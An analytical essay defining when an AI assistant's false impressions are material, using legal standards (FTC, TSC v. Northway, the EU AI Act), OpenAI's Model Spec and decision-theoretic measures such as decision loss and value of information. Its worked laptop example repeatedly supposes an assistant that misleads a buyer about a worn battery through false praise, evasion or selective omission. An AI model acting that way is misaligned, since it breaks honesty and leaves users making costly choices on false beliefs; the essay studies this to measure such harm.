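# Materiality as change in a user's choice: decision-theoretic definitions, measures and incentives

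## What makes a false impression material?

An error is material if it matters to a decision. The term comes from law, where courts and regulators need a way to pick out the mistakes by sellers and companies that deserve a remedy. We need a similar test for AI systems that answer questions, because almost every answer leaves something out. A false impression is a belief that a message or a silence gives the user, and that is less accurate than the belief an honest and relevant answer would have produced. Many false impressions are harmless, so a rule that treated them all alike would be useless.

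Most attempts to separate material false impressions from immaterial ones look at what the person is about to do. Suppose someone asks an assistant about a refurbished laptop. Probably nothing follows if the assistant gets the colour of the charging cable wrong, but if it says a worn battery is in good condition, the person may buy a laptop they would otherwise have refused. This intuition leaves open how likely the effect has to be, whose reaction counts, and whether the error must change what the person does or only what they think. Legal texts have settled these points in different ways.

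### Three legal wordings

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, condensed decades of its cases into a single test in a letter to a congressional committee (FTC, 1983). A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning "likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision" about a product or service. A false belief alone therefore does not make a claim deceptive. An advertisement may misdescribe an objective difference between two products, but the misdescription is not material if the difference is unlikely to affect what consumers choose.

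In the letter, the FTC says consumers are injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception, and it calls injury and materiality two names for the same concept. It also takes preferences as given, so if buyers prefer one product to another, nobody has to show that they have good reason to. The conduct affected need not be a purchase. One complaint the agency cites concerned Volkswagen's inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which could only affect people who already owned the car.

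Although the definition concerns choice, in practice the agency rarely reconstructs anyone's decision and mostly judges materiality by the type of information involved. It presumes that express claims are material, on the reasoning that a business would not pay to advertise something its customers did not care about. It also presumes materiality for claims that significantly involve health or safety, and usually for claims about a product's cost or effectiveness. Where no presumption applies, it may ask for evidence, such as a survey, credible testimony, or a higher price for the product with the advertised feature than for an otherwise comparable one without it.

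American securities law uses a different wording, which comes mainly from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and placed five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. TSC's shareholders then received a proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders for their votes, recommending that they sell all of TSC's assets to National in return for National securities. Northway, a shareholder, sued over what the statement left out. The appeals court sided with Northway on several omissions and defined material facts as all facts that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important.

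The U.S. Supreme Court thought that bar too low. If companies were liable for omitting anything a shareholder might conceivably care about, managers would protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information", and shareholders would make worse decisions. The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote, though the fact need not have changed the vote. Or equivalently, in the wording that later cases repeat, the missing fact must have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". In 2011, according to the law firm Proskauer, the Court applied the phrase again in a case about a drug manufacturer, and refused to replace it with a bright-line rule that only statistically significant reports of side effects could be material.

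Under the "total mix" standard, whether an omitted fact is material depends on what the reader already knows. The proxy statement in *TSC* did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it prominently disclosed National's 34% stake, its five seats on the board and the positions those five people held at National. A reader therefore already had most of what the omitted fact would have conveyed, and the justices declined to call the omission material as a matter of law.

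They also explained why they did not ask whether the shareholders would have rejected the deal. In the abstract, they wrote, that would perhaps be the ideal question, but nobody can answer it with certainty after the event. A lower court had earlier come close to such a test, asking whether an error may have led a stockholder to give a proxy when he would otherwise have done the opposite.

The European Union's AI Act does require a changed decision. Article 5(1)(a), in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. This is much narrower than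 the American provisions, as one would expect of an outright prohibition backed by heavy fines.

Whether an error counts as material depends partly on the verb in the definition. Under "could affect" or "might affect", an effect need only be possible, so with enough users nearly any error passes. If a thousand people read a laptop listing that omits a scratch on the lid, perhaps three would have decided against buying the laptop had they known. Under "would affect", the error must affect the reader whom the test treats as standard, and the scratch probably fails. The FTC's "likely" is closer to "would", and when FTC (2016) restated the test in an enforcement policy, it wrote that the practice "would likely affect" conduct or decisions. Even so, "would" need not mean "would for most people", since the agency's 1983 letter counts a material practice as deceptive if it misleads a significant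 minority of reasonable consumers.

The drafters chose to use a reasonable consumer or shareholder as a stand-in for the actual reader, which is useful because an advertiser writes for thousands of strangers. Where a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as terminally ill people, the FTC judges the claim by its effect on an ordinary member of that group. The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law, which the agency cites, goes further. A fact is material there if a reasonable person would regard it as important in deciding how to act, *or* if the speaker knows that this particular listener is likely to, because of his or her own peculiarities. The second condition rarely applies to an advertiser, but it could often apply to an assistant in a long conversation with one person who has explained what they want the laptop for.

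### Understanding or choice

In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) instructed the assistant that, by default, it should not mislead people, whether through intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". This wording uses "would", as *TSC* does, but it refers to a change in the user's understanding and doesn't mention choice.

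The qualifier also applies to only half of the rule. An omission has to be material before it counts as a lie, whereas an intentionally untrue statement counts however little hangs on it. The OpenAI text rules out even white lies, and gives the example of a user who has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive him. Replying that she surely will if he is truly sorry is a violation. It makes no difference whether the reassurance would alter anything he goes on to do. (The FTC, by contrast, requires materiality for false claims and omissions alike.)

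Nearby wording in the same version is a little closer to a standard based on the user's decisions. It says the assistant should be forthright about its own knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions, especially anything a reasonable user "might find surprising or consequential". "Might" sets the lower bar, and "consequential" at least refers to effects on the user. Explicit instructions can override this default. In one example, a developer tells a bot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and the OpenAI text treats Fred's answer that it isn't sure as acceptable.

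The October wording may not be the latest. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), published that December, announced a further revision with principles for users under 18. The general approach to honesty seems to have survived into 2026, since OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still describes truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can override. The same post cautions that the Model Spec is a target that the company's models do not yet fully meet.

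One practical reason to write the rule in terms of understanding is that the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, as OpenAI notes in that post, and it rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with an answer. To judge whether an omission distorts someone's picture of a battery, the assistant needs to know about batteries and have some idea of what the person already believes. To judge whether the omission alters their purchase, it also needs to know their budget, their alternatives and how much they would mind being wrong. The drawback is that the rule is vague. "Materially" implies that only some changes in understanding are big enough to count, but the October text gives no scale for measuring them. The user's choice supplies one, because a shift in belief is either large enough to change the decision or it isn't.

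### The laptop as a decision problem

Decision theory, the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty, has standard names for the parts of such a choice. In the refurbished laptop example, suppose the condition of the battery is the only thing about the machine that the user is unsure of.

The uncertain fact is the *state*. Here there are two possible states, a good battery and a worn one, and the user cannot control which of them holds. The user's *belief* is the probability they give to each. Write *p* for the probability that the battery is good, so that the probability of a worn one is 1 − *p*. The *decision set* contains the options open to the user, in this case buying and not buying. Each pairing of an option with a state leads to an outcome, and the *utility* of an outcome is a number for how good it is for the user:

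| | Battery good | Battery worn |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | +100 | −200 |
| Do not buy | 0 | 0 |

The numbers represent the user's own preferences. They might roughly follow money, but they can also include the nuisance of returning a bad laptop or the embarrassment of one that dies during a presentation. Their scale is arbitrary, so doubling every entry, or adding ten to each, would not change how the options compare. Only the relative sizes of the differences between entries matter. This user minds getting a bad laptop twice as much as they would enjoy getting a good one.

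Since the user does not know the state, they cannot simply read the better option off the table. The usual rule is to weigh each outcome by its probability and add up. The result is the option's *expected utility*. Not buying always yields 0. For buying:

Expected utility of buying = 100*p* − 200(1 − *p*) = 300*p* − 200

The *best choice* is the option with the highest expected utility under a given belief. Buying is better than not buying when 300*p* − 200 is greater than 0, or *p* is greater than 2/3. At exactly 2/3, the two options tie. A user who is 90% confident in the battery has an expected utility of +70 from buying, so they should buy. At 50% confidence, it is −50, so they should not.

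The 2/3 threshold depends only on the utilities. If a good laptop brings a gain *G* and a worn one a loss *L*, buying is best when *p* exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*), which here is 200/300. Someone who keeps their laptop plugged in all day would have a much smaller *L* and could sensibly buy on much weaker evidence about the battery. Neither buyer is mistaken, and in this sense the model formalizes the FTC's policy of taking preferences as given.

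The "best" choice in this sense is the option that fits the user's beliefs and utilities. A user who buys at 90% and finds the battery worn has lost 200 but still made the best choice given what they believed. People may also choose something other than the best option, for example when they buy a laptop on impulse or because the shop is about to close. The legal tests mix good judgment with actual behaviour to some extent, since what a *reasonable* consumer would do depends partly on each.

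The "total mix" also matters because it determines *p* before the assistant adds or omits anything. If the shop's listing already states that the battery holds 55% of its original charge, the assistant's failure to call it worn will hardly affect the user's choice. If the listing doesn't mention the battery's condition and the user has no other information about it, the same omission could determine whether the user buys.

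Expressing "would have chosen differently" in these terms takes two beliefs. The *honest belief* is the set of probabilities the user would hold after an honest and relevant answer from the system, and the *induced belief* is the set they hold after the message it actually sent. Suppose an honest answer about this laptop, one that mentioned its age and heavy use, would leave the user at 50%. The assistant writes only that the machine is in great condition, and the user ends up at 90%. Buying is the user's best choice under the induced belief but not under the honest one. The proposal is that a false impression is material exactly when the user's best option under the induced belief differs from their best option under the honest belief.

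## When does a false impression change the user's best choice?

To calculate with this proposal, write *h* for the honest belief and *i* for the induced belief, each of them a probability that the battery is good. Let U(*a* | *p*) stand for the expected utility of option *a* worked out with belief *p*, and let best(*p*) be the best choice under *p*. A message causes a *choice change* when

best(*i*) ≠ best(*h*)

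and the *decision loss*, which economists also call regret, is

U(best(*h*) | *h*) − U(best(*i*) | *h*)

The induced belief affects the loss only by determining which option the user picks. We then value that option using the honest belief. If we used the induced belief instead, the user's choice would always look at least as good as the alternative, because misled users think they have chosen well.

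Suppose an honest answer would give the laptop user a belief of 0.5, but the assistant's message gives them a belief of 0.8. At 0.8, the expected utility of buying is 300 × 0.8 − 200 = 40, so they buy. Under the honest belief, buying is worth −50 and not buying is worth 0, so they would not buy. The message changes their choice, and the decision loss is 0 − (−50) = 50. Now suppose the honest belief is 0.75 and the induced belief is 0.9. Buying is worth 25 under the honest belief and 70 under the induced one, so the user buys either way. The decision loss is 0, even though the message has made them too confident about the battery.

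*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) gives the general rule for a choice between two options with a single threshold. If the threshold lies between the false and correct beliefs, the loss is proportional to the distance from the correct belief to the threshold; otherwise it is zero. For the laptop the factor is 300, so the loss is 300 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 50.

The same number is the most the user could have paid for the correct information without regretting the purchase. An assistant that leaves this user at 0.8 has therefore withheld an answer worth 50 to them. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on rewarding accurate forecasts, likewise equates what a forecaster loses through a mistaken belief with the value of the information that corrects it. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) defines regret in the same way for a person who does not yet know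 which of many threshold decisions they will face.

The distance a belief moves is a poor guide to the loss. A message that moves the user's belief from 0.1 to 0.6 causes no loss, since they refuse the laptop at both ends, while one that moves it from 0.66 to 0.67 changes their choice. Frankel and Kamenica prove more generally that no decision problem has a loss that behaves like an ordinary distance between beliefs.

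With only two options, how far a message pushes the user past the threshold also makes no difference. If the honest belief is 0.5, a message that raises it to 0.7 and one that raises it to 0.99 both cost the user 50. With more options, the distance can matter. Suppose the shop also sells a battery guarantee for 30, which changes the two outcomes to +70 and −80. Buying with the guarantee is then best between roughly 0.53 and 0.8, and buying without it is best above 0.8. The message that leads to 0.7 now costs the user only 5, because they also buy the guarantee, while the one that leads to 0.99 still costs 50. The earlier case in which the belief rises from 0.75 to 0.9 is also no longer harmless. At 0.75 the purchase is worth 32.5 with the guarantee and 25 without it, so a user who skips the guarantee because they believe 0.9 loses 7.5. An assistant that did not know about the guarantee would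 have judged this false impression immaterial.

### A yes-or-no test and a loss

Choice change and decision loss can disagree. If the honest belief is exactly 2/3, buying and not buying are both worth 0. Any push upwards makes buying the single best choice, so a yes-or-no test may register a change, but the user gives up nothing. Just below the threshold, at 0.66, the loss is 2. Compare a user whose honest belief is 0.9 and whom a false warning drags down to 0.6. They forgo a purchase worth 70. Each of these last two users has had one choice changed, and a test that only counts changes would treat them alike. (A tie can also occur under the induced belief. Frankel and Kamenica then suppose that the person picks either option with equal probability, which halves the loss.)

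This is a good reason to prefer the loss when the aim is to find serious errors. However, detecting a changed choice between two options requires only the user's threshold, while computing the loss also requires a utility scale. Losses for different users are comparable only if their utility tables use a common unit, such as money.

Decision loss is also an expectation, so a lie that causes a loss on average can still turn out well for some users. Of the users whose belief that the battery is good rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because of a message, half will find that it is good. They are 100 better off than if they had heard the truth and not bought the laptop. The other half are 200 worse off, so the average is −50. If we judged messages by results, we would excuse half of these identical lies because the users were lucky, and we would count an honest answer as harmful if it put someone off a good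 laptop.

Courts sometimes consider whether a deception left the person worse off. Levmore (2007) discusses *Stromberger v. 3M* in *Judging Deception*. 3M wanted to cut about two hundred salespeople. It announced higher quotas, planned to dismiss those who missed them, and offered better terms to anyone who resigned first. Stromberger resigned, then noticed that 3M had not dismissed everyone who fell short. Judge Richard Posner rejected his fraud claim, partly because Stromberger could not show that he would have been better off without the alleged deception. Levmore expects that most judges or juries would have found it more likely than not that he was worse off.

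To show a decision loss, Stromberger would have had to prove only that staying had a higher expected utility than leaving, given an honest account of the company's plans, and not that he would have kept his job. The comparison of expected utilities is still hard to establish, because his chance of keeping the job probably depended on how many colleagues resigned.

### Compared with what?

Both formulas compare the misled user with a user who got an honest answer. One could instead compare them with a user who heard nothing, with the same user a moment earlier, or with a user who got the best message the speaker could have sent. To see what difference this makes, replace best(*h*) in the loss with best(*b*), where *b* is the belief under the chosen baseline, and keep valuing the options with *h*:

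U(best(*b*) | *h*) − U(best(*i*) | *h*)

When the baseline is the honest answer, the result is never negative, because no option beats best(*h*) under *h*. With other baselines, the result can be negative, which means that the message improved on the baseline.

Suppose the shop's listing describes the battery as good as new, and the user puts the probability that the battery is good at 0.8. The assistant has the service record and knows that the machine is old and heavily used, so an honest answer would lower the user's estimate to 0.5. The user mentions that they are about to order and asks about delivery. The assistant answers that question accurately, says nothing else, and the user buys. The assistant's reply has changed nothing compared with the user's earlier belief or with silence, but the user has lost 50 compared with the honest answer.

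If silence leaves beliefs unchanged, no omission could ever be material on this baseline. The law treats omissions differently. In *TSC*, the Supreme Court compared the information shareholders had with what they would have had if the missing fact had been added. One can defend the verdict of no change on the ground that the shop, not the assistant, caused the false belief, but while that may matter for blame, it doesn't solve the problem with omissions.

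The earlier belief does have a practical advantage, since researchers can ask users what they think before the conversation starts. Abdulhai and colleagues, who study deception by AI systems, use it as the baseline in a measure built on regret. In a 1982 argument that he cites in the later essay, Levmore suggested a related standard, that courts might tolerate misinformation in business deals when the misinformed party acts as they would have without the information. An oil company that finds oil under a farm and tells the farmer there is none would seem to meet this standard, because the farmer sells at the price he would have accepted had he never asked. But he could have sold for far more if the company had answered honestly.

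The user's belief after a silence differs from their earlier belief when the silence is itself revealing. Suppose the user, still at 0.8, asks directly whether the battery is worn. If the assistant refused to answer, the user would become suspicious, drop to 0.6 and not buy. Instead, the assistant truthfully replies that this model has an excellent reputation, and the user stays at 0.8. A partial correction is a different case. A user at 0.9 who learns only that the battery "isn't new" falls to 0.7 and buys the laptop with the guarantee, whereas the full truth would have taken them to 0.5.

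| Case (honest belief 0.5) | Loss against earlier belief | Loss against silence | Loss against honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant leaves the listing's claim uncorrected | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Assistant evades a direct question | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Assistant corrects the belief halfway (guarantee on sale) | −45 | −45 | 5 |

The negative entries are correct, because the half-correction helped the user even though it left them misled. Only the last column shows a loss in all three cases, which is the main reason to use the honest answer as the baseline.

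### Lying, deception and damage

Sobel (2020), in the influential game theory paper *Lying and Deception in Games*, models a sender who knows the state of the world and a receiver who hears the sender's message and then makes a decision. The baseline is the best message the sender could have sent. Sobel distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably.

A *lie* is a message with an accepted meaning that the sender believes to be false. Identifying a lie requires no theory of the listener, but identifying *deception* does, because deception concerns what the listener comes to believe. A message is deceptive if some other message would have left the listener with a belief closer to the truth. This means that the belief after the deceptive message is a mixture of the belief after the other message and a belief that gives the truth zero probability. With only two states, the deceptive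 message leaves the listener with less probability on the true one. For example, if the battery is worn, and one reply leaves the user 20% sure of that where another would have left them 50% sure, the first reply is deceptive, and the mixture is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 0%. A message is *damaging* if another available message would have led the listener to a decision with a higher payoff.

If everyone knows that people exaggerate in letters of recommendation and discounts the letters correctly, readers end up with accurate beliefs despite the lies. A true but partial answer, however, is deceptive when the full answer was possible. Deception need not harm the user, because it may not change their choice. Suppose the battery is good, and a grudging reply leaves the user with a probability of 0.75 that it is, where a franker one would have left them at 0.9. They buy it in either case.

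Materiality is therefore closer to what Sobel calls damage than to what he calls deception. He compares his scheme with the FTC's policy and observes that the agency's conditions for deception, which include a material effect on the consumer, correspond to damage. He thinks this is sensible for an agency meant to protect consumers. OpenAI's rule about withholding what would change the user's "understanding" is closer to his notion of deception. Sobel also identifies kinds of preferences for which deception is always damaging.

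Sobel considers using the listener's earlier belief as the baseline but rejects it, because a listener's beliefs might become less accurate whatever the speaker says. For example, a buyer might turn suspicious as soon as anyone talks to them. By that baseline, every message to this buyer is deceptive, even though the choice of message makes no difference. On Sobel's definition, a listener who responds identically to every message cannot be deceived, and a speaker with finitely many messages always has one that does not deceive. Sobel also wants partial disclosure to count as deceptive when full disclosure is possible, as in the last row of the table. He suggests the word "persuasive" for a message that leads someone to act differently from how they would have acted on their earlier belief.

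Sobel's own baseline has a different problem, because the definition does not require the better message to be honest. Suppose the assistant knows that the battery is worn. The user starts at 0.9 and distrusts warnings, because too many salespeople have talked down the cheap model to them. If the assistant says plainly that the battery is worn, the user falls only to 0.7 and buys. If it falsely said that the battery was a fire hazard, the user would fall to 0.3 and walk away. By Sobel's definitions, the plain warning is both deceptive and damaging, while the lie is neither if no other message works better.

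That may be acceptable in a theory of strategic communication, but it is a perverse standard of honesty because it faults a truthful speaker for not exaggerating. The obvious fix is to compare only with honest messages. This leads back to the honest answer, worded so that this user will take it in. Showing the distrustful user the service record might work better than telling them what is in it.

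Sobel also shows that a listener can be better off when some messages are damaging. Suppose an adviser always wants the listener to aim slightly higher than is good for the listener. In equilibrium, the adviser may sort cases into a few coarse categories and put those just above a dividing line into the higher one. These messages are damaging because the listener would have preferred the lower category. The listener knows this happens but can't tell when, and still prefers the rough advice to an equilibrium in which the advice carries no information.

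The argument assumes that useless talk is the only alternative. In the standard version of this game, both sides would do better on average if the listener learned everything the adviser knows, but the adviser cannot credibly promise to reveal it. Someone who can bind the speaker to honesty in advance has a third option, and the developer of an assistant can at least try to do this.

### Statements that mislead and inform

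Using the honest answer as a baseline requires someone to decide what it would have contained. Craswell (2006), in *Taking Information Seriously*, a law review article on misrepresentation and nondisclosure, proposes that courts make the plaintiff do this. A plaintiff who alleges that an advertisement made a product sound too reliable would also have to specify what the seller should have said instead, and the seller could reply that the alternative would have been worse.

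One statement often conveys several things. Craswell argues that legal scholars tend to treat information as separate bits, each true or false, so that the false ones can be deleted without loss. Kraft once advertised, truthfully, that each of its cheese slices contained five ounces of milk. The FTC found that the advertisement also implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, which was false because processing removes some of the calcium. Banning the sentence would also remove the true fact about the milk.

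In another case, Hewlett-Packard sold printers with an "economy" ink cartridge that was only half full. Some buyers presumably didn't realize that "economy" meant less ink. Deleting the word would have misled more of them, and not mentioning the cartridge at all would have hidden a useful fact. Craswell concludes that if the company should have done anything differently, it should have said more.

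A shop labels a laptop "professionally refurbished". A technician has tested the main board, and buyers correctly infer that it is sound. They also wrongly infer that the technician probably replaced the battery. The label leaves them certain that the board is sound and 90% confident that the battery is. Without the false inference, they would be certain about the board and 50% confident about the battery. With no label, they would be 70% confident about the board and 50% confident about the battery. A failed board would cost any buyer 300.

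Two kinds of people read the label. The traveller has the utilities from before, +100 with a good battery and −200 with a worn one. The desk user keeps the machine plugged in and gets +100 or +60. On the honest belief, buying is worth −50 to the traveller and +80 to the desk user. The decision losses are:

| | Label stays | Shop removes label | Label adds "original battery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | 50 | 0 | 0 |
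| Desk user | 0 | 80 | 0 |

The label leads the traveller to buy a laptop they should not, while removing it leads the desk user, worried about the board, to refuse one that would have suited them. If the two sets of utilities share a scale, removing the label lowers the average loss only when travellers make up more than about 62% of readers. So Craswell is right that prohibiting a misleading statement can do more harm than the statement itself. He describes the FTC and the courts as deciding such cases in a similar way, weighing the share of consumers misled against the seriousness of the error, so that a small share is enough when the stakes are high.

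The last column weakens the argument considerably, though, because two extra words remove both losses. Craswell accepts that adding information is often the best remedy, but he points out that it has drawbacks, mainly that each disclosure competes for attention with others that may matter more. This is a serious constraint on a label or a thirty-second advertisement, but a much weaker one in a conversation, where the assistant can add a sentence about the battery and the user can ask what it means. For an assistant, the argument gives little support to a misleading answer. It has more force against rules so strict that the assistant declines to answer whenever some part of the answer might mislead, since a refusal would leave the desk user with the outcome in the middle column.

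Two FTC decisions that Craswell contrasts show the same gap. In one, the agency stopped a seller from claiming "significant" fuel savings for a device that helped only very old cars, and only slightly. Two years later, it allowed a claim that heat detectors offered a "significant" gain in safety over smoke detectors, although one expert called the extra protection marginal at best. It reasoned that some consumers would value even a small amount of added protection from death by fire. Some heat detector buyers would still have bought one with an accurate belief about its benefit, but few buyers of the fuel device would have.

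One commissioner, dissenting in part, wanted a middle course between allowing the claim and forbidding it, in which the seller would explain that the added benefit was real but small. Buyers who cared about small risks could still have chosen the detector, and the rest would have known how little benefit they were paying for.

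## Can a fact matter when a falsehood about it changes nothing?

Decision loss measures the effect of a message. Decision analysts have an older measure, the *value of information*, which applies to a fact regardless of what anyone says about it. It is how much a decision-maker's expected utility rises if they can learn the fact before choosing. A false impression can cause no decision loss even though learning the fact it concerns would be worth a lot to the user.

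### The price of an answer

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, worked out the idea in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He objected to attempts to apply Shannon's theory of communication, which measures information by probabilities alone, to other kinds of problem. By that measure, news of losing everything in the stock market carries as much information as news of having whale steak for supper, if the two events are equally likely. Howard argued that such a theory could never describe how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker, because it leaves out the consequences.

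He imagined a clairvoyant who offers, for a fee, to reveal the true value of one uncertain quantity. The offer is worth

expected utility of choosing after learning the fact − expected utility of choosing now

Before the clairvoyant speaks, the decision-maker has to find the best choice for each possible answer and weight the results by how likely each answer currently seems. Shachter (1999) explains in *Efficient Value of Information Computation* that the gain over choosing without the answer is never negative, since an extra observation cannot lower what a good decision-maker expects to achieve. He also notes that a difference in dollar values only approximates the true value of information. This does not affect the laptop figures, which treat utility as if it were money.

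In Howard's example, a company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The company does best to bid 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would raise that to 28/96, and learning the rival bid would raise it to 54/96. So the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as the cost, although its range is only twice as wide. A company that knows the rival bid can decide whether it wins the contract, while one that knows only its cost still has to guess what will win. Learning its cost would nearly always change the company's bid, to somewhere between 1 and 1.5, but would add only 1/96 to its expected profit, so a fact can change almost every choice and still have very little value.

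Howard treats the value of a clairvoyant's information as an upper limit on the value of any real source's, since a real source may suffer from "incompetence or mendacity". An assistant may have either fault. The guarantee that information never hurts holds only if the listener knows how reliable the source is, so a user who trusts a dishonest assistant can end up worse off than one who chose unaided.

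### The battery at 0.75

The laptop user whose honest belief is 0.75 expects to gain 25 by buying now. If they could learn the battery's condition first, they would buy only if it was good. They would then have a 0.75 chance of gaining 100 and would otherwise walk away with 0. Their expected gain would be 75, so learning the fact is worth 75 − 25 = 50.

A message that leaves this user at 0.9 has a decision loss of 0, since they buy either way. The battery's condition is material even though this falsehood about it is not. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, use "material" in the same way, for an observation whose value of information is positive, and they prove when the graph of a decision is enough to rule this out.

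"It matters to the decision" can mean two things. Under the *fact test*, a fact matters if learning it could have changed the user's choice. Under the *impression test*, it matters if this particular false impression of it did change the user's choice, which is what decision loss measures.

| User and honest belief | Induced belief | Value of learning the battery's condition | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
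| Desk user, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Traveller, 0.75 | 0.9 | 50 | 0 |
| Traveller, 0.5 | 0.8 | 50 | 50 |
| Traveller, 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 | 170 |

If the honest belief leaves both conditions possible, a false impression about the battery can cause a loss only when learning the battery's condition has some value. If learning it has no value, one option is best in either condition, and so it is best under every belief in between. The desk user, who gets +100 or +60, is in this position. The converse does not hold, because learning the condition has value for the traveller at 0.75 even though a false impression need not cause them a loss.

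The last row is more worrying because this traveller is already nearly sure that the battery is worn, so they have little to learn but a great deal to lose if someone talks them out of it. If the assistant knows that the battery is worn and an honest answer would say so, the honest belief is 0. The fact is then worth nothing by this calculation, because nothing remains to be learned, yet a lie that sells the laptop costs the user 200. When the assistant knows the answer, the fact test therefore has to start from the belief the user would hold without the fact, as the clairvoyant's customer does.

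The options on offer also affect the two tests differently. If the battery guarantee is available again, buying now is worth 32.5 to the traveller at 0.75. Learning the battery's condition first is still worth 75 in total, so the value of the fact falls by 7.5, from 50 to 42.5. The false impression at 0.9 now leaves the traveller 7.5 worse off, whereas without the guarantee it did no harm.

*Making Information More Valuable* (2022) shows that adding a single option raises the value of information if and only if it makes the agent more sensitive to information. The guarantee is a hedge, so it reduces the traveller's need to know. Adding a separate decision is different. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that if information is worth more in one decision problem than in another, the first is equivalent to the second with an independent decision added. The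 battery has no bearing on the desk user's purchase, but if that user is also wondering whether to take the machine on a trip, the same fact is worth something again.

### The shareholder's vote

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's standard in *TSC*, a fact can be material without having changed the vote. Materiality depends on how likely it is that the fact would have had "actual significance" in a reasonable shareholder's deliberations. Earlier, in *Mills v. Electric Auto-Lite* (1970), the Court required no proof that the defect in a proxy statement had been decisive, so long as the defect was material and the solicitation was an essential link in the deal. It described a material defect as one with a significant propensity to affect the voting process, a description much closer to the fact test than to the impression test.

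The stated purpose of the proxy rules also supports this conclusion, since they exist to let shareholders make an informed choice and not merely to ensure that the terms are fair. On this view, a shareholder who approves a good deal based on false figures has still lost the chance to make an informed choice, though their decision loss is zero.

In the dispute over the price of TSC's shares, the proxy statement reported that an investment bank thought the exchange fair, partly because it offered a "substantial premium" over market prices. A reader using the prices in the statement would have calculated a 27% premium on TSC's preferred stock. But the bank had valued the National warrants, which were part of the payment, at about $3.50 each, while the market price in the statement was $5.25. With the bank's figure and the share prices from the day the companies set the exchange ratio, the premium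 was 19%. The Court left for trial whether readers would have been misled in this way and whether the difference was material.

Suppose a holder of the preferred stock would accept any premium above 10%. They would vote yes at either 27% or 19%, so by the impression test the error is immaterial to them. Under the fact test, the error can still be material, because for all they knew the premium might have been 5%. The Court did not ask what premium any shareholder would have accepted.

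However, the fact test matches the Court's standard only loosely. Van Merwijk and colleagues count a fact as material if learning it has any positive value. A traveller at 0.99 would gain 2 on average from learning the battery's condition, so the fact is material to them. This is uncomfortably close to the "might" standard, which the Court rejected because it suggested a mere possibility, "however unlikely". Howard's measure gives an amount, so one could repair the fact test by requiring a minimum value. But the Court's threshold concerns how likely a reasonable reader is to find the fact important, and a utility figure does not translate directly into that likelihood.

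The two also differ over whose knowledge counts. National and a mutual fund, Madison, had accounted for 8.5% of the reported trades in National's common stock in the months before the proxy statement. Northway argued that these purchases suggested possible price manipulation. The appeals court thought shareholders should have learned of them and judged for themselves. That is sensible from a shareholder's position, because the purchases are evidence about whether someone rigged the price, which is well worth knowing.

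The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that if there was no manipulation, the purchases had no bearing on the reliability of the market prices, and leaving them out could not have misled anyone. The fact test, applied from the shareholder's uncertain position, would make the purchases material. The Court's answer depends instead on the truth that the company knew. In that respect it resembles a comparison with the honest belief, since an honest and complete account would have left shareholders no more suspicious than silence did.

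The Court was stricter about the evidence that National controlled TSC. If the statement had omitted National's 34% stake and its five board seats, the omission would have been material as a matter of law, whether or not National had control. This was because the Court would not resolve doubt about control against disclosure if the people responsible for the statement shared that doubt, and because even influence short of control would obviously matter to shareholders.

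### Reasons that never tip the balance

"Actual significance" in someone's deliberations covers more than either test does. Suppose a laptop is worth 100 to a buyer, less 60 if the battery is worn and less 60 if the screen is faulty, and each defect has an independent 50% chance. The expected value of buying is 40. A buyer who learns only that the battery is worn still buys, because the expected value is then 10. Learning the battery's condition alone therefore has no value, and the same is true of the screen's. Learning both is worth 5, because a buyer who finds both defects can decline to buy.

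Howard's bidding example is similar. The bidder gains 29/96 from knowing both its own cost and the rival bid, slightly more than the 28/96 total of their separate values, 1/96 and 27/96. Applying the fact test one fact at a time would therefore miss some combinations that matter. The Court checked for this when it considered the omissions about National's control both separately and together.

Combining facts doesn't solve the whole problem. If each defect lowered the laptop's value to the buyer by only 30, the laptop would be worth buying even with both, so no answer about the battery, alone or combined with other facts, could change the choice. A sensible buyer would still count a worn battery against the laptop and would object to being told it was fine. The battery's condition is immaterial under both the fact test and the impression test, because a reason counts under either test only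 if it can change which option is best. The Court's wording can at least cover a fact that people consider but find outweighed by others.

People also want to know some facts for no practical purpose. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) derives the value of information from its use in a decision and sets curiosity aside as an exception. In the experiments in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026), subjects could pay for information about their own preferences over schools. In one experiment, they had a 0% chance of admission to the school in question, so the information could not help them, but about 17% offered to pay for it anyway. These subjects also tended to pay more in another of the experiments, and they deviated further from the theoretical prediction. Curiosity thus seems to affect what people will pay for useful information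 too, so willingness to pay is an imperfect measure of what a fact is worth for a decision.

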